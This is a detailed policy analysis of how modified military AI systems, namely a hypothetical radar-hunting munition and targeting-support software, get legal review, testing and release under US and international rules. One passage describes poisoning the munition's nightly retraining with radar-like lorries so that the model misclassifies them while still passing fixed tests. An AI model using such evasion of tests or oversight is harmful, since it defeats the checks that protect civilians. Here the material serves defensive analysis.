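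American rules are just as broad. A 2011 Air Force instruction, since replaced, covered weapons the service modified as well as those it bought. Paragraph 2.9.c of the directive sets no minimum size for a change that requires legal review, whereas a modified weapon needs new senior approval only if it differs "substantially" from the approved one. Read literally, 2.9.c would require legal review even for a new battery. In practice, someone in the programme office has to decide which changes get reviewed, and the directive does not specify who.

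Governments at the Geneva talks have been trying to settle which modifications to a weapon should require legal review. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for review of modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain proposed changing "significant" to "material", which its delegate called more familiar to lawyers who review weapons.

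The tests give different answers for the changes that the munition's users and maker want:

| Test | Add launcher trucks | Hunt radars at the edge of a town | Retrain the model for the same targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide | Review | Review if the new use counts as a new method | Review |
| Directive 3000.09, paragraph 2.9.c | Review | No review under this paragraph, because nobody modifies the munition | Review |
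| UN draft, December 2025 | Review | No review, for the same reason | Review if the effect is significant |

The trucks are the simplest case. They are lawful targets if they belong to the enemy's forces, so the lawyer assesses whether the munition can distinguish them from civilian trucks, which the original review did not consider.

A legal test that applies only to modified weapons can miss an unmodified munition that an operator sends to a place the lawyer never considered. The senior review would catch the problem for this munition, because it requires a full legal review before fielding. A semi-autonomous missile has no such second check. If a force starts firing it into towns after years of using it in the desert, a staff lawyer will advise on the attacks, but nobody has to reopen the legal finding on the missile itself. This may not matter if the original lawyer expected the missile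 to be used in towns.

A retrained model's better overall score can hide a legal problem. Suppose that in a test the old model wrongly attacks 20 objects, of which 18 are enemy decoys and 2 are civilian weather radars. The new model wrongly attacks only 10, but 8 of them are weather radars. If an engineer reported only the totals, the lawyer would see that errors had halved but not that attacks on civilian radars had quadrupled.

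A sensible test is whether a change affects any fact the lawyer relied on in the original review. A new battery usually doesn't, but it might if the lawyer relied on the old one running out after 40 minutes. The programme office needs a list of those facts to apply the test, so the original review should include one.

### Request 4: retrain every night

The unit's technicians cannot approve nightly retraining themselves, because paragraph 2.9.c makes the owning organisation responsible for the review.

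If a military AI system gets a new model every morning, whether each model counts as a new weapon matters more to an ally that is party to Additional Protocol I than to the United States. Article 36 of the protocol requires legal review of new weapons, so the ally has to decide when an existing weapon has changed enough to count as new. US policy also covers modifications, but it doesn't specify whether to review each model or the process that produces them.

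One option is to review every version. This fits the literal wording of 2.9.c and means a lawyer would have assessed the model that flies. But it would require up to 365 reviews a year for one munition, and a lawyer who had to approve a new version every day would probably end up checking only that the forms were complete. Each review would also need new test results, and Wood and Hamilton warn that testing and validation can take longer than a supplier needs to build the next version.

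A second answer is to review the retraining process once and set bounds on what it may produce. The lawyer would approve the kinds of data allowed, the parts of the model that may change, a fixed set of tests and a maximum number of mistakes for each kind of civilian object. A retrained model within these bounds would count as the weapon the lawyer has already reviewed. If a new model failed, the munition would keep the previous one.

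Fixed tests find only the faults their designers thought of. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. An enemy who knew about the nightly learning could drive lorries with radar-like transmitters past the sensors for a week. The model might learn to treat that kind of lorry as a radar and still pass every test, because the test set contains no such lorry.

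As with senior approval, each new model must be compared with the version the lawyer reviewed, not the one before it. If each nightly model could make 1 per cent more mistakes than the last, the number of mistakes could double in 70 nights without any model exceeding the limit.

The third answer is to forbid learning in service. The munition would keep one model until the owner released a reviewed replacement. This is easy to enforce, and the lawyer's finding would always concern the model in use. But a frozen model can also become less lawful to use. If the enemy brings in new decoys, or aid agencies arrive with radios absent from the model's training data, the old version may make more mistakes every week, while a retrained one would have learned to distinguish them from real targets. Someone would therefore still have to check whether the old finding holds.

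The French ethics committee would allow weapons to learn, but only while offline. The munition would learn on the ground between flights, so the committee might accept request 4 if people controlled the data and the resulting changes. The committee would reject a munition that changed its own model in the air.

The second answer, with some additions from the other two, is the most practical. The owner could submit the nightly retraining scheme as the "intended modification", and the lawyer could approve it for a trial period of perhaps a month. Someone outside the unit would release each model, and new kinds of target or terrain would always need a separate review. Nothing in 2.9.c rules this out or confirms that one review of a process covers all the models it produces. The general counsel, who is responsible for guidance on significant legal issues in this field, could settle the point.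 Until then, the technicians can collect data and train trial models, but should not load them on munitions for combat.

### What international texts require

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* was launched by the United States in 2023 and has been endorsed by more than 50 states. It calls on states to make sure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that teach themselves or receive continuous updates. It also names legal reviews as one way to keep military AI within the law. The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

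For the munition, this would mean checking each morning that the abort command works and that the weapon still stops at the boundary of its assigned area. These checks are worthwhile, but they would not reveal that the model had begun to mistake weather radars for military ones. The declaration also does not specify when a changed system needs a new legal review.

The Geneva talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have gone into more detail. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop the munition from enlarging its own box, but it would hardly affect request 4, where technicians run the learning overnight.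 The draft's separate clause on modifications fits request 4 much better, although it uses "should" rather than "must".

In September 2026, the day before the talks ended, the American delegate said that the United States "cannot accept" that clause, according to a United Nations transcript. The objection is surprising because the Pentagon's own directive already requires legal reviews of modifications. The delegate referred to explanations given at earlier meetings, so the objection may have been to the wording or to an international commitment rather than to the reviews themselves.

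Other delegations disagreed about what the clause should test. Britain objected that the draft would test whether the modification itself complies with the law of war, rather than whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully. Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central". It pointed to earlier American wording as a possible solution and saw an advantage in asking whether the circumstances of lawful use had substantially changed. That question would be useful for the munition, because a retrained model that was reliable only in dry weather would change those circumstances even if its average score stayed the same.

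According to another United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had by then replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the draft because he found the older terms unhelpfully ambiguous. Directive 3000.09 uses "substantially" to decide which modified weapons need new senior approval. "Material" sets no fixed threshold either, but it directs attention to whether a change would have mattered to the original decision.

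The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day, Turkey stated for the record that states must conduct the legal reviews in the text only according to their own existing obligations. Turkey also interpreted the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Under that interpretation, a commander could authorise several areas before launch and let the munition move between them.

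The Geneva report also characterises a lethal autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of", and the chair recorded that what it was designed for does not matter. A missile with an autonomous mode that its owner never plans to switch on could therefore count as autonomous under the report, although it is semi-autonomous under US policy.

The report's wording may cover much more than missiles. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari observes that it includes weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. On a literal reading, a sensor or an analytical program might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could feed information to one, and parties to the protocol might then have to review it under Article 36. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the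 same as the old one, and Sari is unsure whether governments intended the wider result. If they did, a change to the headquarters software that nominates radars as targets could need legal review even if the munition stayed the same.

The experts' report was meant to inform a decision at the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. A majority there wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but every decision needed consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that by 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" in the text and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold strongly favours a treaty and considers the result a failure.

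JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC, which had published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Until governments agree on firmer rules, Article 36 and national policy will continue to determine whether a modified weapon gets another legal review.

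### Advisers inside the company

Wood and Hamilton want to speed up reviews without making them less thorough. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when the product is ready. They argue that when review comes late, weapons buyers fall behind the technology, and engineers have to redo every version already built on any defect the review finds.

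In request 5, for example, an adviser who saw early test results for the contractor's new recognition model might notice that it had trouble with weather radars and ask for more examples of them before the engineers finished training. A lawyer who first saw the model after training would have to send it back.

The advisers would give their input "at a company's discretion", and Wood and Hamilton present the lack of added oversight as an advantage. That discretion also lets the company choose not to ask about the problem it most wants to avoid. If the company does ask, the adviser may start working to its deadlines and may find it hard to reject a design they helped to shape. A salesman could also tell customers that a military lawyer had been involved from the start, which might sound like approval.

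Some of this is easy to prevent. A lawyer who has not worked with the firm, never the adviser, should sign the legal review. It would also help if the government paid and promoted the adviser.

It is harder to decide what the adviser should report to the reviewer. Engineers will stop asking awkward questions if the adviser reports everything, but the reviewer may never learn that the firm ignored a warning if the adviser reports nothing. A reasonable compromise would keep the conversations private but require the firm to hand over all its test results, including those from abandoned versions. The reviewer could then find the weather radars without knowing who first noticed them.

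An adviser at the company would be less useful for request 4. The adviser could help write the bounds for the retraining, but the system would be retrained at the unit's base, on data from the day's flights. Someone at the base would have to notice that the same lorry had driven past the sensors every day for a week.

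## Testing and releasing a changed system

Every change to a fielded weapon's software needs testing, including the many that never reach a senior official. Request 5, the contractor's new recognition model for the same radars, may be one of those changes. Before a unit loads the new model, testers have to find out whether it is at least as safe as the old one, and someone has to decide whether their evidence is good enough.

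### What the directive requires after fielding

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 covers all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever route the Pentagon used to buy them. Its rules on later changes start once a weapon has finished initial operational testing, the first full trial in realistic conditions. From then on, the Department of Defense requires the following:

1. Data collection on the system continues (paragraph 3.c).
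2. Testers check that software changes have not degraded "critical safety features", using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. They also look for new operating states (3.c.(1)).
3. Each new or revised operating state gets extra tests of its own (3.c.(2)(a)).
4. A change in how the system moves between states may lead to new operational tests of the whole system (3.c.(2)(b)).

The chief operational tester directs the last two, so an owner who receives no instructions from that office might conclude that the safety check is enough. The directive does not list the critical safety features either. For the hypothetical munition, they would presumably include the abort command, the edge of the box and the time limit.

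It is harder to collect data from a munition than from an aircraft. An F-35 lands with its recordings, but a munition destroys itself, so testers get only what it sends over the data link before impact. Flights in which the enemy jams the link may be the most likely to go wrong, and testers get the least data from them.

### Three operating states and a fourth

An operating state is a condition the system can be in, and the directive's "state transition matrix" is a table showing which states can follow which. Suppose the munition has three states. In "search" it circles and looks for radars, in "track" it follows a possible radar and compares it with the library, and in "attack" it dives. In principle, each state can be followed by itself or by either of the others, so the table has 3 × 3 = 9 entries.

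Now suppose an update adds a fourth state, "re-attack", in which a munition that has broken off its dive climbs and lines up for another. The table grows to 4 × 4 = 16 entries:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | No | No (new) |
| Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (new) |
| Attack | No | No | Yes | Yes (new) |
| Re-attack | Yes (new) | Yes (new) | To be decided (new) | Yes (new) |

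The one extra state adds seven entries to the table of possible moves between states. Testers have to check the forbidden moves as well as the permitted ones, because a munition that jumped from search to re-attack would line up an attack on something it had never identified.

The undecided entry, whether the munition can go straight from re-attack to attack, matters most. If it can, it dives a second time without checking the target again. In the half-minute it spends climbing, the radar may have driven away and a civilian lorry may have stopped in the same place. If the munition has to return to track first, it must recognise the radar again, which is safer but gives the crew time to switch the radar off and leave.

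This example also shows why a new state can justify retesting the whole munition. A dive used to end the flight, but the munition can now attack, climb and attack again until its battery runs low, perhaps drifting towards the edge of the box each time. Testing only the climb would not show whether the 40-minute limit still works halfway through a third attempt.

The new model in request 5 changes what happens during track and how readily the munition moves on to attack, but it adds no state and changes no entry in the table. The directive calls for tests of "revised" states. The better reading is that the track state has been revised, since the decision to attack depends on it. An owner could argue that "track" is the same status as before, because the directive defines an operating state only as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system".

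### How many trials a new model needs

Suppose the owner has to show that the munition attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the harmless transmitters it meets. Testers present it with one harmless transmitter per trial. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of no failures in *n* trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials. If the munition completes 299 trials without a failure, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

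Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a changed system's failure rate is below *p* takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) independent trials, rounded up, with no failures. A limit of 1 per cent takes 299 trials, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

The stricter limit may be worth the added burden. If the munition passes 50 harmless transmitters in one search and has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each, it has a 39 per cent chance of attacking at least one. If the chance for each is 0.1 per cent, the chance of attacking at least one is about 5 per cent.

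Many good models will fail a test that allows no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the permitted rate, has about a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and represent real use. If a camera takes 299 pictures of one lorry during a single pass, that is closer to one trial than to 299. If the testers collect all their examples at noon in clear weather, they learn little about how the system performs at dusk or in blowing dust. An enemy makes real use harder to represent by looking for conditions the testers left out.

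The count of successes starts again when a model is retrained, because the old version's 299 successes are evidence only about that version. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, notes that separate training runs can produce different models even when the data is identical.

Some evidence from earlier tests may still apply. The new model does not affect the warhead or the airframe, so testers do not have to test those again. They can also run recordings from earlier trials through both models and study every case where the outputs differ. These replays cannot fully replace test flights, because the old model helped steer the munition during the recorded trials, and the new one might have steered it closer or to a different viewing angle.

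The contractor may also have trained the new model on the same recordings, in which case a good score could just mean that the model has memorized them. To guard against this, the manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs, and testers should add to it over time.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a version that should fail will pass by luck. Suppose the contractor submits 20 versions, each of which would attack exactly 1 in 100 harmless transmitters. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Under request 4, nightly retraining would produce 20 versions in less than three weeks. Testers need to count the failed versions and require more trials as the number of attempts rises.

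### Request 5: a new recognition model for the same targets

The contractor's claim that its model is more accurate needs unpacking first. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it can improve while the most dangerous kind of mistake becomes more common. In this invented test, each model examines 100 enemy radars and 900 harmless transmitters:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
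| Radars it recognises, out of 100 | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless transmitters it takes for radars, out of 900 | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers, out of 1,000 | 981 | 987 |

The new model is more accurate and misses far fewer radars, but it would attack a third more harmless transmitters. The manual requires test plans to include measures besides accuracy, such as recall, the share of real radars that the model finds, and precision, the share of its "radar" answers that are correct. Recall rises from 90 to 99 per cent, while precision falls slightly, from 90.9 to 89.2 per cent. Neither figure shows the rise in wrongful attacks as clearly as a count of them does, so the programme office should ask for the count.

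If the contractor corrects this and submits another version, a reasonable test plan would begin with the safety features. The new model shouldn't affect the abort command, but a larger model needs more computing time and power. The munition might respond to an abort a second later than before, or run out of battery after 35 minutes.

Testers would then run the model on 2,995 withheld recordings, each from a separate encounter with a harmless transmitter. If the model makes no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent in conditions like those in the recordings. A computer could run this test in an afternoon, but collecting the recordings might take years.

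Flight tests come last. If each flight gives ten independent encounters, 30 flights provide 300 trials, just enough for the 1 per cent limit. Reaching 0.1 per cent by flying alone would take 300 flights. Flights are still necessary because they test the complete munition. Engineers often shrink or convert a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the manual tells testers to consider how this affects the model's behaviour.

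If the results are good and the new model stays within the scope of the existing approval, it can replace the old one without new senior approval. The modification still needs a legal review.

### Who releases the new version

Directive 3000.09 does not name anyone to sign off an ordinary update, so the release follows the normal acquisition and security rules. At least four parties are involved:

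| Who | What they decide about the new model | What they do not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Whether to accept the contractor's version and put it forward for release | Whether its own tests were independent enough |
| Testers | What the evidence shows, and how far it can be trusted | Whether the benefit justifies the risk |
| Authorising official | Whether the security risk is acceptable | Whether the model recognises radars well |
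| Unit | When to install the version, and whether the right copy has loaded | Whether the version is fit for use |

An authorising official who grants an "authorization to operate" accepts the risk that someone could break into the software or tamper with it. This is not approval of the whole update, because a secure model can still mistake a weather radar for a military one.

Accepting the risk of accidents is a separate decision. Under long-standing Pentagon practice, the programme manager can accept low and medium safety risks, a more senior acquisition executive accepts serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition accepts high ones. The manager of the hypothetical munition could therefore release a minor fix alone, but should refer a known chance of hitting civilians to a more senior official.

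Guidance from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering calls for combining the results of contractor, government, safety, security and operational tests into one body of evidence for the decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme can proceed. This saves time and lets the decision authority see, for example, that a security fix has slowed the abort command. But a mistake in the shared data can mislead everyone who uses it.

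### Rules for faster software

The Pentagon wants software to reach troops much sooner. Its preferred route is the software acquisition pathway, which lets a programme deliver software in frequent small releases instead of one large product. Users commit to staying involved throughout, and the programme regularly assesses whether the software is useful to them.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) makes this pathway the preferred one for all the department's software acquisition. (The Trump administration prefers "Department of War" to "Department of Defense".) The instruction covers everything from office programs to software embedded in equipment. It treats testing as continuous rather than as a final step, so automated checks should run whenever a programmer changes the code. Operational testers must join early and accept automated results as evidence if they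 are realistic enough.

Testing in simulation suits some parts of the invented munition very well. A computer can run thousands of simulations a night to check that the code never lets the munition leave its box. Simulation suits the recognition model less well, because the result depends on how closely the simulated radars and lorries resemble real ones. Testers can reject a poor simulation because the instruction requires evidence to have "sufficient operational fidelity", but it sets no numerical threshold for fidelity.

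The instruction also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated code changes to safety-critical functions, and it keeps the developers accountable for them. The rule that moves the munition from track to attack is clearly safety-critical. For software that itself uses AI, organisations must set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use.

If one authorising official has accepted standard evidence about a piece of software, others are expected to accept it too. This avoids repeating security checks, but a second user may connect the software to different equipment. The evidence should describe the original set-up in enough detail for the second official to notice any differences.

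New commercial models have a much tighter deadline. In an AI strategy memo signed by Hegseth on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its chief AI office to have the latest models deployed within 30 days of their public release. The department is to make companies' ability to meet this schedule a main criterion in future purchases. The deadline could apply to headquarters software built on a commercial language model, but it would not apply to the munition's recognition model, which is not released to the public.

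The December 2024 text of the Pentagon's operational test manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore offers no procedure for the models subject to the shortest deadline.

The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers, and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in law. Congress has written some operational testing into law, but the tests of a changed weapon in section 3 of Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the memo, read broadly, might let the board waive them. The under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for setting up the board, also oversees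 standards for developmental testing under the directive.

Other recent policy calls for more rigorous testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the difficulties of testing systems with little or no human involvement. In its June memorandum, the White House gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, including systems already in service. The memorandum allows classified versions, so the public may not see all of the methods.

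### A smaller test office

Much of this depends on the chief operational tester's office, which Hegseth cut in May 2025. The office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, according to The Washington Times (2025), and his order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ordered contractor support to end within seven days, although leaders could ask to keep particular contractors. In the order, he predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

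A year later, Congress's auditors found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the oversight the office can provide (GAO, 2026). The loss of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense reports that some remaining staff have more programmes to cover, or programmes in areas they do not know well (*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). A ship specialist judging the munition's new model might not think to ask whether the 299 trials were independent.

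The office also oversees only a small part of the Pentagon's fast-track work. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This pathway skips some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. Two years earlier, the office had received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of these programmes. Its staff told GAO that the services could use such pathways to avoid operational tests.

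A weapon that is not on the list must still meet section 3 of the directive, which applies regardless of the weapon's oversight status. But the extra tests for new states depend on direction from the chief operational tester, whose staff may not know that a state has been added unless the owner tells them.

Outsiders will find it harder to check how the Pentagon tests modified weapons. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, describes the end of the public reports and critics' warnings that cuts to the testing office could lead to costly mistakes. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, has archived the office's older annual reports and oversight lists after they became much less accessible. The archive covers only earlier findings, so it cannot show how testers treat weapons modified in the future.

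### Mission data as a model for fast change

Electronic warfare units have long made quick changes under central control. For example, the reprogramming centres that write the F-35's mission data can update that data in weeks or months without changing the aircraft or its core software.

Mission data is easier to control than a trained model because people can read it. An entry for a radar might hold its frequency and the interval between its pulses. An engineer can compare the old and new files line by line and see exactly what has changed, but this kind of comparison is not useful for the millions of numbers inside a recognition model.

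Adding one entry to a signal library can affect how the system identifies the others. If the library already holds 200 signals, engineers have to compare the new one with all 200 to make sure the system can tell them apart. The system could confuse a new enemy radar with a similar civilian weather radar even if both entries are correct.

Allies that fly the F-35 can generally alter the mission data for their own aircraft but not the core flight software, which the American-led F-35 programme and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, control. Even Britain and Australia depend on access to the American base in Florida for their mission data files. Israel has more freedom than other buyers and has fitted its F-35s with some of its own electronic warfare equipment and software.

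The owner of the invented munition could copy this arrangement by letting allies add radar signals in a fixed format, testing each new library at a central laboratory and keeping the recognition model locked. But a pilot who receives a wrong identification may notice something odd before firing, and the munition would attack without that check.

### Ukraine's changes within days

Wood and Hamilton write that Ukraine's forces have adapted software, electronic warfare and equipment within days, which the United States and other NATO countries generally cannot do. Ukrainian drone units often deal directly with manufacturers, so a pilot who loses drones to a new jammer can tell the engineers the same day.

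Public accounts describe this speed in much more detail than the checks. The Ukrainian defence ministry has a procedure for approving new drone models, which it simplified during the war. It is less clear who must test a software update to a drone already in use, or whether anyone counts failures by version. Units and manufacturers presumably try an update on a few drones first to avoid wasting more.

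Combat is a severe test that quickly exposes common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If an update makes one drone in five lose its link, a unit flying 100 drones in a day will know by evening. A fault that makes one drone in 1,000 attack the wrong target would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in those 100 flights, and the crew might not recognise it if it did.

Ukraine's experience is therefore a good argument for quick fixes to navigation, radio links and resistance to jamming, especially when an operator still picks the target. It is a weaker argument for releasing a new target-recognition model within days. A country fighting off an invasion may also reasonably accept risks that another would refuse in peacetime.

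### Version control and rollback

A munition's behaviour depends on its software, model, signal library, maps and control station, so the software version number alone is not enough to predict it. With three models, four libraries and two versions of the control software in use, 24 combinations are possible, and testers may have examined only a few. The owner should publish a list of permitted combinations, and the munition should block launch with any other.

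The Department of War's software instruction requires a verifiable history of where software came from and how engineers built it. The unit can then use a digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file since its release. Because the signature doesn't confirm that the unit has received the right file, the technician also has to compare the version with the release order. Operators need to see the version too, particularly while some munitions carry the new model and others the old one.

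Releasing the model to one unit first would limit the damage from a fault that the tests missed. The owner should set the conditions for returning to the previous version in advance, for example one attack on a harmless transmitter or an unexplained rise in the number of radars found. Otherwise, people who have worked for months on the new version will have to decide under pressure whether a mistake is serious enough to withdraw it.

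Both the test manual and the software instruction call for a way to reverse a change. Under the manual, testers are to support the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem. The commander can stop using the munition at once, while the programme office works out which version is safe to restore.

Rolling back to the old version can also cause problems. The old model may be unable to read a library written for the new one, or may reopen a security hole that the update closed. The enemy may also have introduced decoys that only the new model recognises. Testers should therefore test the rollback before they release the new version, and the programme office should check that the old version still suits current conditions. A munition already in the air cannot be rolled back, so the operator would have to abort its mission, which is possible only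 if the data link still works.

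## Changing the thresholds and target categories of decision-support software

The headquarters program that suggests where to send the invented munition may have had none of the senior review, legal review and testing that the munition went through. Paragraph 1.1.b.(7) of the U.S. Department of Defense directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Staff officers who lower the program's threshold, as request 6 proposes, therefore trigger no review under the directive, even though the munition could then be sent to different places.

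### Rules that still apply

Before a nominated object becomes a target, American staffs put it through target development, in which analysts work out what it is, exactly where it is, what it does for the enemy and what is around it. Intelligence specialists then vet it by checking the intelligence behind the nomination. Finally, the staff validate it by confirming that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also check it against a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

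Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of checking a target. But the checks apply to each target separately, and nobody is required to ask why the software proposed twice as many targets one day as it had the day before.

The rules of engagement also stay in force, since a lower threshold cannot make a vehicle a lawful target. But a lower threshold can weaken a rule without changing its wording. Suppose the rules require two means of identification and the staff count a nomination by the program as one of them. A vehicle that previously scored too low to be nominated would now already have one of the two identifications it needs.

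A 2023 Pentagon instruction on civilian harm calls on commands to study the civilian surroundings of their operations, reduce the risk to civilians and learn from incidents. This work requires staff, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards.

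The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply to software as well as weapons. They call for "explicit, well-defined uses", testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and auditable methods and data sources. The June White House memorandum also covers national security AI in general. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, describes the memorandum as an instruction to adopt AI faster, although it also ordered officials to prepare standard test methods. The software procedures that Harper reported in September apply too, but they mostly cover how code is written and released. A threshold is usually a setting, so a headquarters could change it without a new software release.

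### Request 6: lower the threshold

Suppose the program scores 10,000 vehicles in the region, of which 500 are enemy launchers. Unlike the trucks in request 3, these launchers carry their own air-defence radars, so the munition's approval already covers them. The program nominates every vehicle that scores above the threshold, and ten analysts have eight hours each (4,800 minutes in total) to check the list.

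| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, out of 500 | 300 (60%) | 450 (90%) |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged, out of 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 475 (5%) |
| Nominations | 395 | 925 |
| Share of nominations that are correct | 76% | 49% |
| Checking time for each nomination | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |

The officers have a good reason for their request. At the high threshold the program misses 200 launchers, each of which could shoot down an aircraft, and at the low one it misses only 50. But the low threshold adds 530 nominations, and only 150 of them, or 28 per cent, are launchers. Most of the added nominations are wrong because there are 19 other vehicles for every launcher, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

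The shorter checks could matter as much as the extra mistakes. Suppose analysts with 12 minutes per check catch 90 per cent of wrong nominations. At the high threshold, they would miss about 10 of the 95. At the low threshold, they would miss about 48 of the 475 if they worked equally well, but about 143 if having only five minutes meant they caught 70 per cent. To keep the checks at 12 minutes, the headquarters would need 23 or 24 analysts instead of ten.

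The list can also become less accurate when nobody changes the threshold. If the force destroys 400 of the 500 launchers, the software at the low threshold will find 90 of the remaining 100 and still flag 475 other vehicles, so only 16 per cent of its nominations will be correct. A threshold that suited the first week of a war may be a poor choice for the fourth, when analysts have grown used to trusting the list.

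The munition provides a second check, because it has to recognise a radar before it attacks. This check is less useful if the same decoys or civilian transmitters confuse both the headquarters program and the munition. Even at the stricter error limit in the testing example, a search that passed 50 harmless transmitters carried about a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. At that rate, every 20 searches based on wrong nominations would produce one such attack on average.

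### Who should approve it

Under the current rules, the headquarters can probably approve request 6 itself. The directive doesn't assign the decision to anyone, and the officer who runs the program may have the access needed to make the change. The commander responsible for the target list would be a better choice, since the decision requires weighing missed launchers against wrongful attacks and analysts' time. The intelligence staff should first run both thresholds on recent recordings and show the commander a table like the one above. A lawyer should also review the results, because the rules of engagement may have been written assuming a shorter and more reliable list.

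The headquarters could also get most of the benefit with less risk by keeping the high threshold for nominations and using the lower one to decide where to take a second look. A drone or satellite would examine the 530 extra vehicles, and analysts would nominate only those that the new evidence supported. This takes longer, and a mobile launcher may leave before the second look.

The directive still applies to the munition. If the longer list leads commanders to send the munition to places unlike those where it was tested, the owning organisation may need to arrange more tests. The organisation will know this only if it is told that the headquarters has changed the threshold.

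British rules would apply more directly to the software, because the Ministry of Defence's AI policy covers decision-support systems. If a list went from three-quarters correct to half correct, a new ethical risk assessment would probably be needed.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven, the real American counterpart of the headquarters program, is much larger. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks objects that its models recognise, and helps staff move possible targets through the steps towards an attack. According to Just Security, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson revealed that US forces had used Maven in targeting since at least the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

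Several organisations can influence what Maven presents as a target. Palantir, an American data company, builds the platform, and other suppliers provide some of the models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from images and maps, ran the programme for several years. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the memo that made Maven a program of record also ordered the Pentagon's chief AI office to take over oversight and the Army to handle future contracts.

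A change can start in several places. A supplier can retrain a model to recognise a new type of vehicle. A government office can decide which models a command receives. Headquarters staff can filter the results by area, type or score, and the commander decides which kinds of target matter most. A change in priorities can have as much effect as a change in threshold. If analysts have time for only the first 200 nominations, ranking radars above fuel trucks determines which targets they examine.

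Little is public about which Maven users may change a category, a threshold or the order of the list, whether a second person must approve the change, or what the system logs. Palantir sells its products partly on their access controls and audit records, but that does not show how a particular headquarters has configured them. A useful log would record the old and new settings, the model version, who made the change, and the number of nominations before and after. If the log recorded only who approved each strike, investigators could see that an analyst had accepted a wrong nomination, but not that the list had doubled shortly before.

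Settings need attention because a model's performance depends on where forces use it. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Current models are surely better, but weather, terrain and camouflage can still change the effect of a threshold.

The number of people affected is growing quickly. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the department had moved from asking whether AI-enabled warfare works to asking how to extend it to more than three million users. Most of them will never choose a target, but those who do may rely on categories defined by someone in another headquarters.

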